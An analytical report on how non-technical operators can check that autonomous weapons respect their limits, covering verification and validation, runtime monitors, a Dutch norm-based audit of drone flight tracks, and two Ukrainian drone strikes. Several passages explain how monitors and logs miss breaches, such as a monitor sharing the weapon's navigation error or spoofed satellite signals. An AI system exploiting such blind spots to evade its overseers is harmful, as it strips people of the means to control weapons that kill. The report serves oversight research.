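# How operators without technical expertise can check that autonomous weapons obey their limits

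## What an operator has to check, and what can be seen

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American armed forces. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive kept its definition from the first edition of 2012. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the group of government experts who discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in Geneva, has a similar definition and clarifies that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand. For example, a weapon told to attack radar transmitters in one valley before noon is autonomous if nobody picked out the particular transmitter it hits. These definitions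 are not settled law. In November 2026 states gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), and left open whether it will be binding.

An autonomous weapon's sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or speed, and its software compares the readings with a target profile that people stored in advance, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains. This does not require artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s.

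An autonomous weapon attacks when its surroundings match a target profile, so the person who launches it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats this as the core problem. A person firing a rifle controls the result by aiming, but much of the control over an autonomous weapon comes from limits on which types of target it may attack, in what area, and for how long. Human control therefore depends largely on whether the weapon keeps to those limits.

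### Three degrees of human involvement

Military and academic writers usually describe a person's role by its relation to a "loop" of decisions. A human in the loop authorises each attack. A human on the loop supervises and can stop the weapon, but the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing. If the human is out of the loop, nobody has any part after launch.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon lets the operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, matches the first label to "in the loop" and the second to "on the loop", but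 only roughly. Some of the directive's semi-autonomous weapons are homing munitions that lock on to a target after launch. The crew follows procedures meant to ensure that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. Nobody approves the final lock, so the crew relies on those procedures to make the weapon lock on to the target they chose.

The hardware also doesn't show how involved the operator is. The same analysis describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with a supervising operator, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. What needs checking depends on how that rule is enforced. It may be a software lock that blocks unapproved attacks, but if only standing orders require approval, the software could attack without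 it, so the crew's conduct needs checking instead.

### Who acts on a report, and what they know

Monitoring reports whether the weapon has crossed a boundary. Several people may have to act on that information, so "operator" here means anyone who must do so, whether they launch the weapon, supervise it or review its record. (The directive's glossary covers only a person who operates a platform or weapon system.) Most operators are non-experts, meaning they are trained to use the weapon but not to read or analyse its software.

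The operator has the least time to check the weapon. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* says that operators guide the weapon, observe it and end its engagements, and argues that in some ways they have less control than anyone else involved. They know the procedures for starting and stopping the weapon and whatever weaknesses their training covered. They see a distant weapon only through an interface of panels, buttons and screens. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) describes the risks of operators trusting the machine too much or too little. Designers can add displays that show part of the software's reasoning, but Puscas warns that these add complications and can weaken control.

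A commander decides whether to use the weapon and sets the area, the period and the categories of target. After a reported breach, the commander also decides whether to launch another. Just Security's essay on human judgment argues that commanders who thoroughly understand the risks do not need to code, just as nobody expects them to master the physics of bullets. That seems right about coding, but the comparison with bullets is weaker. A thousand test firings reveal a lot about the next shell from the same batch, while a thousand good flights over farmland may reveal little about how image-recognition software will perform over a town. The essay concedes that no testing can predict every outcome and that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform.

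Legal reviewers work earlier, mostly from documents and test results. They carry out the weapon review, in which a state examines whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. The essay argues that they cannot do this without scrutinising design choices such as the training data, and a lawyer will normally need an engineer's help with that. Investigators come in after something has gone wrong. They start with no more knowledge of the software than the others, but they have time, can call in specialists, and can compare the weapon's log with wreckage and witness accounts.

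### One limit, stated in two ways

A constraint is a limit that the weapon must not break. A simple example is that it must not enter a circular zone of 500 metres around a hospital. People can state this constraint in two quite different forms.

A limit, such as staying at least 500 metres from a hospital, can be stated as a constraint on the weapon's internal logic, meaning the code, rules or learned parameters that turn sensor data into actions. In hand-written code, the constraint is a condition that the program checks before it sends each steering command. The program calculates where the command would take the weapon and rejects it if that position is less than 500 metres from the hospital. A programmer can find that condition and check that no other part of the code can steer the weapon without applying it.

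A learned model has no such line of code. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusted using examples. The constraint has to be a property of the whole model, meaning that for every sensor input within some stated range, the output never steers the weapon into the circle. Nobody can establish that by reading the numbers, so someone has to either prove it mathematically or test a sample of inputs and accept uncertainty about the rest.

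The other form is a constraint on behaviour. The weapon must stay outside the circle from launch to the end of the flight. Anyone who can read a map can check this from the weapon's track, without access to the code. This approach treats the weapon as a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs are all that can be seen. Researchers in a Dutch drone study chose to take the same view.

Neither the track nor the condition in the code can replace the other. A track covers only one flight. If it stays outside the circle, the weapon may still have no such limit in its software and may simply have had no reason to go near the hospital that day. The condition in the code covers every flight, but it applies to the position that the weapon's navigation computes, which may differ from the weapon's actual position.

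Suppose a weapon must stay at least 500 metres from a hospital. Let *d* be its true distance from the hospital, *c* the computed distance, and *e* the largest possible navigation error. Then *d* is at least *c* − *e*, so code that keeps *c* at 500 metres or more guarantees only that *d* is at least 500 − *e*. If *e* is 300 metres, the weapon could pass 200 metres from the hospital while the code worked perfectly. Widening the limit in the code to 500 + *e*, here 800 metres, guarantees a true distance of at least 500 metres. But this guarantee depends on the value of *e*, a claim about the navigation equipment that the operator has to take on trust. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals can push the error above *e*.

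A constraint limits the weapon. A norm is a broader kind of rule that requires, permits or forbids something, and it can apply to the weapon or to the people around it. "Do not enter the zone" applies to the weapon, while "Load the current map of protected sites before launch" applies to the crew. Some protections exist only as norms for people, so inspecting the weapon cannot show whether they were followed. For example, Boulanin and colleagues list control of the surroundings as one kind of human control, which can include keeping civilians out of the area for as long as the operation lasts.

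### Three questions about any report of compliance

Suppose the screen says that the weapon stayed out of the zone. There are three separate things to ask about that message.

To engineers, verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Here, that means checking whether the weapon obeyed its limit, the 500-metre circle. Verification does not cover whether the circle was the right limit to set.

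Operators also need to check that the limit is the right one. This is validation, which means showing that the stated requirements are the ones people need. Suppose the limit is a circle drawn around a hospital to protect its patients. The hospital may have moved them last month to a school two streets away, leaving the circle around an empty building. Or the circle may be in the right place but restrict only the weapon's own position, so that fragments can still reach the wards from 510 metres away. In both cases the weapon passes verification and the patients are still in danger. Non-experts have an advantage here, because someone who knows the town can spot a misplaced circle that a programmer could not detect from the code alone. That advantage shrinks when engineers write the limit in a notation that only they can read.

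The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires rigorous verification and validation but defines neither, and its glossary only spells out the abbreviation. One passage calls for testing software to "validate" that safety features have not degraded after a change, which is verification in the sense used above. The directive also combines the two in its definition of failure, under which a weapon fails if it cannot perform "as intended or designed". The hospital example shows that a weapon can perform as designed but not as intended.

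The operator also has to check whether the weapon's report is true, which even a perfect limit and a sound check of the code cannot establish. Suppose the log gives a closest approach to a hospital of 600 metres, but the navigation was off by 300 metres and the weapon was actually 300 metres away, well inside the circle. The log would still record compliance, because it uses the same computed position that steered the weapon. Reading the log more carefully would not reveal the error. The operator needs a second source that does not depend on the weapon's navigation, such as a radar track or a camera on the ground.

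A monitor can also report a breach that did not happen. The operator may then shut down a weapon that was working correctly, perhaps one that was defending people. After a few false reports, the operator may start to ignore the alarm, which is the under-trust that Puscas describes. A screen with no warning may mean that no breach took place, or that the monitor or the data link has stopped working.

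### Four occasions for a check

The first chance to check a weapon is before use, when engineers can test it, simulate its missions or try to prove properties of its software, and lawyers can review it. This is the best time to examine its internal logic, since the experts are present and the weapon has not been launched. The operator usually receives the experts' conclusion as a certificate or an instruction, and cannot redo the work behind it. But a non-expert can still check whether the zone on the screen matches the zone in the orders, whether the map is current, and whether the software version is the one that passed the tests. The version matters because a finding about one version does not automatically apply to the next. For the same reason, GGE on LAWS proposes that states ensure a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including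 through learning during use.

During use, a runtime monitor can do the checking. This is a separate program that checks a system while it runs and may override it, for instance by turning the weapon away as it nears the circle. It can react faster than a person, and one that runs on board needs no radio link. But the operator verifies nothing at that moment and relies on the monitor's data. If the monitor takes its position from the weapon's navigation, it will have the same 300-metre error and let the weapon through.

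Human supervision during use is a different kind of check because a person can notice things that no limit covers, such as ambulances gathering at a building that no map marks as a hospital. Puscas says interfaces matter partly because they let operators step in when events on the ground have overtaken the plan. To do so, operators need a working link, a display that shows the relevant facts, and enough time to act. But people lose attention after watching a screen for hours, and some systems act faster than anyone can follow. According to the Just Security essay, an operator's intervention under such conditions can become more symbolic than real.

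A review after the flight comes too late to change that flight, but operators can use it to decide whether to ground the weapon, correct the map or change the crew's procedure before the next launch. It is also the only time a non-expert can lay the complete track over the map without hurry and compare it with other sources. The review depends on a record of the flight, and a weapon that explodes on its target normally destroys whatever it stored on board. The reviewer then has only the data it transmitted before impact, if any, and whatever other people or sensors observed.

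## The Dutch drone study: checking behaviour instead of software

*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) describes a procedure based on comparing a drone's track with the zones it had to avoid. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology and Umeå University in Sweden, took their rules from the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Their drone carries a camera and flies a surveillance mission without contact with its operator, so people check it only before take-off and after landing.

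This kind of procedure is a norm-based audit, in which people agree on a list of norms in advance and then compare it with the record of what the drone and its crew did. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024), a doctoral thesis supported by the Royal Netherlands Army, extended the approach to weapons. According to the thesis, the worked model has an unarmed drone because some of the researchers were not comfortable working on an autonomous weapon scenario.

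### From a value to something a person can test

The drone study adapts the Glass Box, a method that Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues designed for artificial intelligence in general in *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019). They point out that the decisions of people and companies are often opaque too, and that society deals with this through audits, contracts and monitoring. They propose treating software the same way, leaving it a black box but surrounding it with a "glass box" of explicit limits on its inputs and outputs.

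The work has two stages. A value such as privacy or safety is too abstract to test, so in the interpretation stage people turn it into norms, and the norms into requirements that concern only inputs and outputs. Each link between levels has the form "X counts as Y in context C", which goes back to the philosopher John Searle. Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses software to decide on mortgages. For a customer of this bank, revealing only information that the tax agency already has counts as respecting privacy. The matching requirement is that only such data enters the system. Someone can check this from the application form without knowing how the software weighs the data.

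The context matters because the same conduct can count as different things in different places. Flying below 100 metres might count as keeping clear of other aircraft over open farmland but not beside a helicopter base. Verdiesen and colleagues therefore say that the list of norms needs updating whenever the context changes. They see a benefit in this because it makes the organisation that sends the drone think about the risks of each new situation. The drawback is that a list's success last month is little evidence that it will work for a mission somewhere else.

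A counts-as statement also runs in only one direction. It means that within context C, if X is true then Y is true. Y can still be true when X is false, because there may be another way to achieve it. For example, one of the bank's norms is that it should grant the mortgage if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income. A bank that also lends to a very rich customer whose payments come to 40% has not broken this norm, which only stops the bank from refusing people below 30%. An auditor who thought the norm forbade that loan would report a breach that never happened. Prohibitions such as "do not enter the zone" are simpler, because entering the zone is a breach.

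In the observation stage, people or programs test whether the system meets each requirement. The results show which norms the system kept and, one level higher in the hierarchy, which values. Aler Tubella and colleagues write, however, that compliance with a value is only "approximated" by compliance with the requirements. In the terms used above, observation is verification, while validation happens during interpretation, when people argue about whether a requirement captures what they care about.

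### Which norms anyone can enforce

Aler Tubella and colleagues adopt two conditions for an enforceable norm, which they credit to earlier work by Javier Vázquez-Salceda and others. A machine must be able to verify the norm with the time and resources available. The check must also be fast enough, and use few enough resources, to run at any moment.

A norm can meet the first condition but fail the second. Suppose the bank requires each decision to be consistent with all its earlier ones. A computer can check this in principle, but the thousandth decision needs 999 comparisons, and 10,000 decisions need about 50 million in total. Somebody also has to define first when two customers are similar. Some norms are also much harder to monitor than to build in. A bank can train a neural network on its past decisions so that new ones resemble them, but it is harder to monitor that no decision differs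 from similar cases by more than a set percentage.

The limits on a drone's route do well on both counts, because a computer can compare a position with a boundary almost instantly. Verdiesen and colleagues also allow people to do the checking by hand, but recognise that a thorough manual check can delay operations. They suggest carrying out less crucial checks at random intervals, or rewriting the requirement so that it is easier to observe, although the easier requirement may protect less.

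Choosing how tight to make the box also involves a trade-off, which the 2019 paper illustrates with interest rates. A rule that the bank may charge at most 1.5 times the central bank's rate gives a ceiling of 6% when that rate is 4%. If the central bank's rate falls to zero, so does the ceiling, and the rule becomes unworkable. Setting the ceiling two percentage points above the central bank's rate avoids this, but the researchers worry that such a box might be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

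A drone's route raises the same problem. A corridor 50 metres wide would produce a harmless violation each time the drone swerved around bad weather. If the only limit is the edge of a large operating area, the drone could circle over one village all afternoon and still pass the check. The right width depends on what the organisation wants to protect and how many false alarms its staff can investigate.

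### Why the software stays closed

Verdiesen and colleagues give two reasons for treating the drone as a black box. The technology is often proprietary, so the people who use a drone may have no access to its software. And the people who must respond to the monitoring may not have the technical background "to understand or check constraints on the internal logic of a drone".

A defence ministry with enough bargaining power could remove the first of these reasons by demanding the source code in its purchase contract. The second would remain, because a drone operator who had the code would still be unable to check it.

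The second reason shows that operators need a check they can follow themselves, but it doesn't show that nobody should inspect the software. A ministry can employ engineers to inspect it and give operators the result. But the operators couldn't then follow the check from start to finish, which Verdiesen and colleagues want them to be able to do for the sake of auditing.

Treating the software as a closed box also has a practical advantage, because the procedure is designed not to depend on any particular AI technique. "Do not enter this zone" means the same for a drone with hand-written rules as for one with a neural network, even after the manufacturer updates the software.

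### Norms that bind the operator

The 2019 method puts limits around a piece of software. Verdiesen and colleagues' main change was to apply norms to the operator as well. They treat a flight as a process that includes the people around the drone, so the norms can require someone to check the weather, obtain approval, carry out safety checks or review the data afterwards.

Without such norms, an audit would miss some serious failures. A drone might take off without authorisation and still return with a flight track that shows no violations. Or it might cross a boundary because the crew gave it an outdated map, and an audit of the drone alone would not explain why it crossed.

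Norms for people also matter for accountability. The researchers use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Verdiesen at one point identifies the drone as the actor and the mission debrief as the forum. This seems inconsistent with the definition, since a drone, unlike an operator who skipped the weather check, cannot justify its conduct or be penalised. The researchers also recommend that operators help write the norms that will bind them, along with the other people involved in the flight and preferably with legal advice.

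### The pre-flight model

To show that the method could work in practice, Verdiesen and colleagues modelled the steps before and after a flight as Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram of a process, with circles for states, such as "map available", boxes for events, such as "calculate the flight path", and arrows connecting them. A token in a circle shows that the state holds. An event can happen only if there is a token in every circle with an arrow to its box. The event then removes those tokens and puts new ones in the circles that the box's arrows lead to. The study used *coloured* Petri nets, in which tokens can also carry data.

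Roughly, an observation adds a token to the net only if the result is positive. So if the crew has a map but the weather is bad, the net has one of the two required tokens, and the mission cannot go forward.

The pre-flight net runs as follows:

1. The crew checks whether it has a map, which the drone needs in order to calculate its path. If not, the crew requests one and checks again.
2. The crew checks the weather, because the camera will not record images in bad conditions. If the weather is unsuitable, the crew replans the mission.
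3. The crew checks three criteria for the route: the area of operation, the restricted operating zone and the electronic warfare threat. If the boundaries of the area are unknown, for example, the process goes back to request them.
4. With all the criteria met, the flight path is calculated and the mission goes for approval. After a refusal, the crew has to resolve the reason before it can continue.
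5. The crew requests a drone, which flies the mission and then returns to the pool for the next one.

When a check fails, a feedback loop sends the process back and the failure becomes a task. A missing token in the net blocks the next event until somebody supplies what is missing, whereas everybody can overlook a blank box on a paper checklist.

The net cannot verify that an observation is correct. If an operator confirms that a map is available, the token appears and the process moves on, even if the map is a year old. A stricter norm could require a map less than a week old, and a crew member could then check the date. Checking the date would still not reveal a mistake on the new map.

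### The post-flight model

After the landing, people start two checks in parallel. In one, the reviewer returns to the three criteria the crew used before the flight to identify the boundaries, and checks whether the drone respected those boundaries. In the other, the reviewer compares the path the drone flew with the path it was supposed to fly.

It's useful to check a drone's flight against both its planned path and its norms. A drone can leave the path without breaking a norm, perhaps by flying around a storm inside its area. It can also break a norm while following the plan exactly, if the plan led through a restricted zone, and then the fault is probably in the planning. If the plan avoided the zone and the drone entered it anyway, an investigator should look first at the drone, its navigation or the weather.

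All the results go into a debrief report, including confirmations that the drone complied. The report serves as evidence for the review that holds people to account, and its comments on violations can lead to changes in the norms or procedures for the next mission. In the study, people do this evaluation by hand.

### One flight and three truth values

Each observation of a flight determines whether a basic statement about it is true or false, and the norms combine these statements. Here the statements are that the drone stayed in its area of operation (*A*), stayed out of the restricted zone (*R*), and avoided the electronic warfare threat (*E*). The flight complies only if all three are true, written *A* ∧ *R* ∧ *E*.

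The following flight is invented, but it uses the study's three norms. The area of operation is a rectangle 20 kilometres from west to east and 10 from south to north. Positions are in kilometres east and north of its south-western corner. The restricted zone is a square from 8 to 10 east and 4 to 6 north. An enemy jammer at (15, 7) makes the area within 2 kilometres of it dangerous. The drone's log contains the positions (1, 1), (5, 3), (9, 5), (12, 3) and (18, 2).

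| Norm | What the reviewer finds | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| *A*: stay in the area of operation | All five positions lie inside the rectangle | True |
| *R*: stay out of the restricted zone | The position (9, 5) lies inside the square | False |
| *E*: avoid the electronic warfare threat | The closest position, (12, 3), is 5 km from the jammer | True |

The combined value is true ∧ false ∧ true, which is false, so the flight did not comply. The crossing alone makes the result false, however well the drone behaved elsewhere. The evidence for the verdict is the third position in the log, which an operator can point to on the map.

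The logic has only two values, and neither represents missing evidence. If the log has a ten-minute gap near the restricted zone, the operator can neither confirm nor refute *R*. Under the rough rule for tokens, an unfinished check would presumably leave a circle empty, just as a failed one would. Before take-off this is a safe default, because the drone stays on the ground. After the flight, a reader could mistake missing evidence for a violation or a violation for missing evidence, so a debrief report should distinguish between the two.

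### What happens between two log entries

The example above treated the log as a complete account of the flight. A real log is a series of separate positions, and the study's three norms do not specify how often the drone must record one. In a second invented example, a drone flies straight at 30 metres per second and logs its position every 10 seconds, so the logged positions are 300 metres apart. The drone can cross a restricted zone 200 metres wide between two records, with one position 50 metres before the zone and the next 50 metres beyond it. A reviewer who looks only at these points will record that *R* is true.

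If the timing of the log is unrelated to the position of the zone, the log will miss about one in three straight crossings of this kind, because the logged points are 300 metres apart and the zone is only 200 metres wide. Logging every 6 seconds would put the points 180 metres apart, so at least one would fall inside the zone on any crossing of the full 200 metres. A drone that only clipped a corner could still go unnoticed.

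Drawing straight lines between the points helps. In this example the line runs through the zone and exposes the crossing. But a drone can turn between two entries. If two positions are only 180 metres apart and the drone flew 300 metres to get from one to the other, it must have made a detour. Ignoring the limits on how sharply it can turn, the greatest possible distance from the straight line is

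½ × √(300² − 180²) = 120 metres.

The line may therefore pass safely beside a zone that the drone actually entered.

The drone flies at most 300 metres between two log entries, so it is always within 150 metres of one of them. If every logged position is more than 150 metres outside the zone, the drone cannot have entered it. For a maximum speed *v* and a logging interval *t*, this margin is *v* × *t* / 2. A position inside the margin means the drone may have entered the zone, but doesn't prove that it did.

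A non-expert can apply this margin with a ruler once somebody has worked it out, but whoever wrote the norm needed some technical understanding to realise that the margin was necessary. The margin also works only if the logged positions are correct. In Verdiesen's thesis, the drone plots its waypoints by satellite navigation. If the reviewer's track comes from the same receiver, the third norm is the hardest to check, because the jamming that makes an electronic warfare zone dangerous may also corrupt the record of the drone's flight there. The procedure also depends on a surviving record, which a one-way weapon may not leave.

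### The oversight framework and its two gaps

The drone model is part of the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, a grid that shows who or what controls a weapon at each stage. Its columns are the periods before, during and after use, and its rows are three layers of control. The technical layer covers the machine, the socio-technical layer covers the people who work with it, and the governance layer covers the institutions that supervise those people. Verdiesen filled in the grid with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use for existing weapons.

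| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller | After-action report |
| Technical | Weapon control status | Guidance of the missile, if it has any | Assessment of the damage |

Both gaps are in the middle column. One is in the governance layer. A search of the academic literature found no process by which an institution oversees a weapon while it is being used. The armed forces have the targeting process, in which staff choose targets and match them with weapons, but they run it themselves and no independent body monitors it.

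The other gap appears when the weapon is autonomous. The thesis counts a weapon as autonomous only if nobody can stop it after launch, which is a narrower definition than the one in this text. A forward air controller can direct the release of an ordinary weapon. With an autonomous weapon, people set the goal and the weapon selects the actions to reach it. Nobody controls those actions while they happen, so the middle cell of the grid is empty.

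The drone model gives little reason to think that the Glass Box fills both gaps, although Verdiesen and colleagues suggest that it could. They assume that the operator has no contact with the drone in flight, and acknowledge that nobody can detect a violation or intervene before the drone lands. The thesis places the examination of the flight path in the "during" column, although a person carries it out after the mission. Verdiesen later lists an instrument for overseeing weapons during use among the crucial tasks for future research. So the model strengthens control before and after the flight but leaves both gaps open. It could still reduce harm over a series of flights if the debrief leads the organisation to correct a map or ground a faulty drone before the next flight.

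### Do users really need no technical skill?

The researchers conclude from their model that users can monitor an autonomous system without the technical skills to understand how it works. This is convincing for the task of comparing a track with three boundaries, because an operator already knows what an area of operation is and can easily see a mark inside the restricted zone.

The thesis contains an invented example with a weapon that puts more strain on the claim. An armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing a road of bombs. It detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away and uses facial recognition to identify three people as members of an enemy group who are aiming weapons at the soldiers. The required confidence is 99%, and the drone reports that it has reached this level and attacks. The review afterwards discovers that the software had identified two of the people with 100%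 confidence and the third with only 97%. An outside auditing committee then examines the technical requirements and finds the reason. The drone had calculated the average for the group:

(100 + 100 + 97) / 3 = 99.

A non-expert could notice the 97% in the records, and a reviewer who was good with numbers might guess that an average was involved. Confirming it took auditors who examined how the system was specified as well as its outputs, which is the kind of inspection the black-box approach is supposed to make unnecessary for users. The error could have been much larger, because in a group of a hundred people, ninety-nine scores of 100% and one of zero also average 99%.

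The wording of the norm was also at fault, because "99% confidence" can apply to each person or to the whole group. Anyone could have asked which was meant during the interpretation stage, even without knowing how to program. In Verdiesen's account, the finding leads to a software change and a new weapon review before the drone flies again. That is a good use of the debrief, but nearly every step after the discovery depends on specialists.

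People may read such numbers differently depending on their technical background. Verdiesen asked 14 experts on autonomous weapons and related fields to discuss versions of this scenario, and obtained 12 usable sets of answers. A computer vision specialist thought 99% confidence was too uncertain and made the system harder to understand, while military participants without that expertise took the same figure as a sign of greater reliability. The group was small and the study was not designed to test this difference, but the answers suggest that users need to know what an output means as well as see it, because a confidence score is the software's own estimate and may be wrong.

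Checking the model also requires technical skill. Verdiesen and colleagues ran the Petri nets in a simulation. In a more thorough method, state space exploration, a computer works out every arrangement of tokens that the nets can reach. This could show, for instance, whether any route leads to take-off without approval. Verdiesen names a suitable tool but notes that its user would need experience with the Java programming language and the Eclipse software platform. As an alternative, she proposes asking experts in military drone flights whether the model matches what they do. She leaves both evaluations to future work.

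No trial with operators supports the claim either. Verdiesen interviewed two operators from the Royal Netherlands Air Force's drone squadron and a researcher who had previously worked for the air force about how they plan, fly and evaluate missions, and their answers helped shape the model. She did not test how many violations operators would find or miss when using the procedure. She also says she did not have time to validate the model, which the researchers call a toy example.

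The Dutch drone study shows that someone can write down a procedure for checking a drone's behaviour, run it as a simulation and base it on norms the Dutch military already uses. We don't yet know whether tired operators with forty tracks to review would catch the one that crosses the edge of a restricted zone. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply by planting known violations in a set of flight records and counting how many the reviewers find.

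### Norms that no track can settle

All three norms in the drone model are about places, but many of the rules that matter most for weapons are not. Proportionality, a principle of the law of armed conflict, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The experts in Verdiesen's discussions picked it as a relevant value, and some added distinction, the duty to tell civilians and fighters apart, which was missing from the list they received. Verdiesen did not translate these values into observable norms. She is convinced that it can be done, but says that research is still needed to find out how far.

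Proportionality is hard to judge by observation because it depends on what the attacker expected at the time, not just on the outcome. An attack that killed nobody may have been disproportionate if the attacker expected many deaths. Civilian harm and military advantage also have no common unit, so nobody can subtract four injured civilians from one destroyed radar station. And reasonable commanders may disagree about what counts as "excessive".

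The Glass Box method could handle proportionality by replacing it with observable requirements. Before launch, the commander might have to record an estimate of civilian harm, state the military advantage and obtain a lawyer's advice. The norms could also forbid attacks on certain kinds of target within 300 metres of an occupied building. Under the method, meeting these requirements would count as respecting proportionality for that mission.

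The recording requirements are easy to audit, but an audit mostly shows that people followed a procedure. A commander can complete the form with a careless estimate. The distance limit applies to the attack itself, but it may block a strike that would have harmed nobody, because the nearby building was a reinforced shelter, and may permit one that kills a family travelling along an open road.

An organisation can reduce these errors by adding exceptions and conditions, but a longer list is harder for operators to check. Even then, the audit would show only that the commander made an estimate before the attack and that the weapon stayed within the agreed distances. To decide whether the estimate was reasonable, a lawyer or a court would have to look at what the commander knew at the time.

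## One-way drones in Ukraine: no link and no flight log

A one-way drone carries an explosive charge into its target, so it doesn't bring back the flight record that the Dutch procedure needs. The public evidence about two attacks in the war in Ukraine comes instead from a manufacturer, who described what his own drones did in the first, and from investigators on the receiving side, who inferred what happened in the second from debris.

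### The ten-drone test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, *New Scientist* reported a Ukrainian test from two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut in an AI setting called "Terminator Mode" and attacked whatever they found. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the article to 10 June and attributes the story to a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. Tom's Hardware identifies him as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Piloted drones inspected the area later, and the count was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

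The account rests on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who was in a position to know but also makes the product. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) therefore qualifies the story with "if true" and adds that Ukraine's rules currently prohibit full autonomy at the final stage of targeting. Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the test.

The only limit Kokhanovskyy describes is a place, "this particular area", where everything would die. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, a newsletter by craigssmith, calls this a "geofenced kill zone", which would mean that coordinates in the software marked its edge. In his quoted remarks, Kokhanovskyy doesn't say how the drones recognised the edge, how large the area was, whether there was a time limit, or whether the drones had to spare any kind of target.

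The later inspection could do little to check that one limit. The piloted drones looked at the target area, where they could find what the ten drones had hit, but a breach would have been a hit outside it, and no account mentions a search there. Two soldiers and a truck are also three targets at most. If one drone hit each of them, the other seven missed, crashed, failed to explode or went somewhere else, though several may have attacked the truck. Artillery and piloted drones also kill people at a front line, so a body found afterwards is weak evidence of which weapon killed the person.

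### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) reported the regional administration's early count of two dead and nine wounded, but did not mention what had guided the drone. The authorities opened a criminal case for violations of the laws of war, according to IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

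Seven weeks after the strike, the New York Times made public the claim that no human had guided the drone to its final target. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, attributes the claim to Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team. The weapon was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. According to these sources, its operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. On the way, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

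Whether this makes the drone "fully autonomous" depends partly on whether the target is the tank, which the software selected, or the petrol station, which people selected. If it is the petrol station, the weapon starts to resemble a semi-autonomous one as defined in the American directive.

### From a missing antenna to full autonomy

Air defence commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones had Nvidia computers and no antennas. A missing antenna is good evidence against radio control, particularly as the fatal drone flew in a group of about six and none of them transmitted, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings. But an operator could still control a drone through a fibre. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, that Russia was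 already testing a Molniya drone controlled this way. Such a drone wouldn't transmit radio signals either, although investigators could look for the glass fibre or its spool. A drone can also fly to preset coordinates without transmitting or selecting a target.

The onboard computer doesn't settle the matter either. UNITED24 Media reported an Nvidia module of the same type in a Shahed attack drone that also had a radio modem for manual control from up to 150 kilometres away. Even specialists have had trouble working out what such parts do. Lenta.ru's *В Минобороны Украины описали новую разработку России словами «противник прогрессирует»* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Beskrestnov found a target-recognition module between the camera and the modem of another Molniya, and said its function was not yet clear to him. StateWatch's *“Molniya” with AI* (2025) says an earlier, supposedly intelligent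 version carried "a video tracker marketed as artificial intelligence".

The strongest evidence was inside the module. Ukrainian officials said its data was not encrypted, so investigators could open the stored terrain images. The drone compared these images with its camera view to stay on course. The officials also said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. If so, the software was built to pick targets as well as to navigate.

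Outsiders have confirmed much less than this. The officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its Jetson Orin model. As Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. The interpretation of the code comes only from Ukrainian officials, who have expertise but represent one side in the war.

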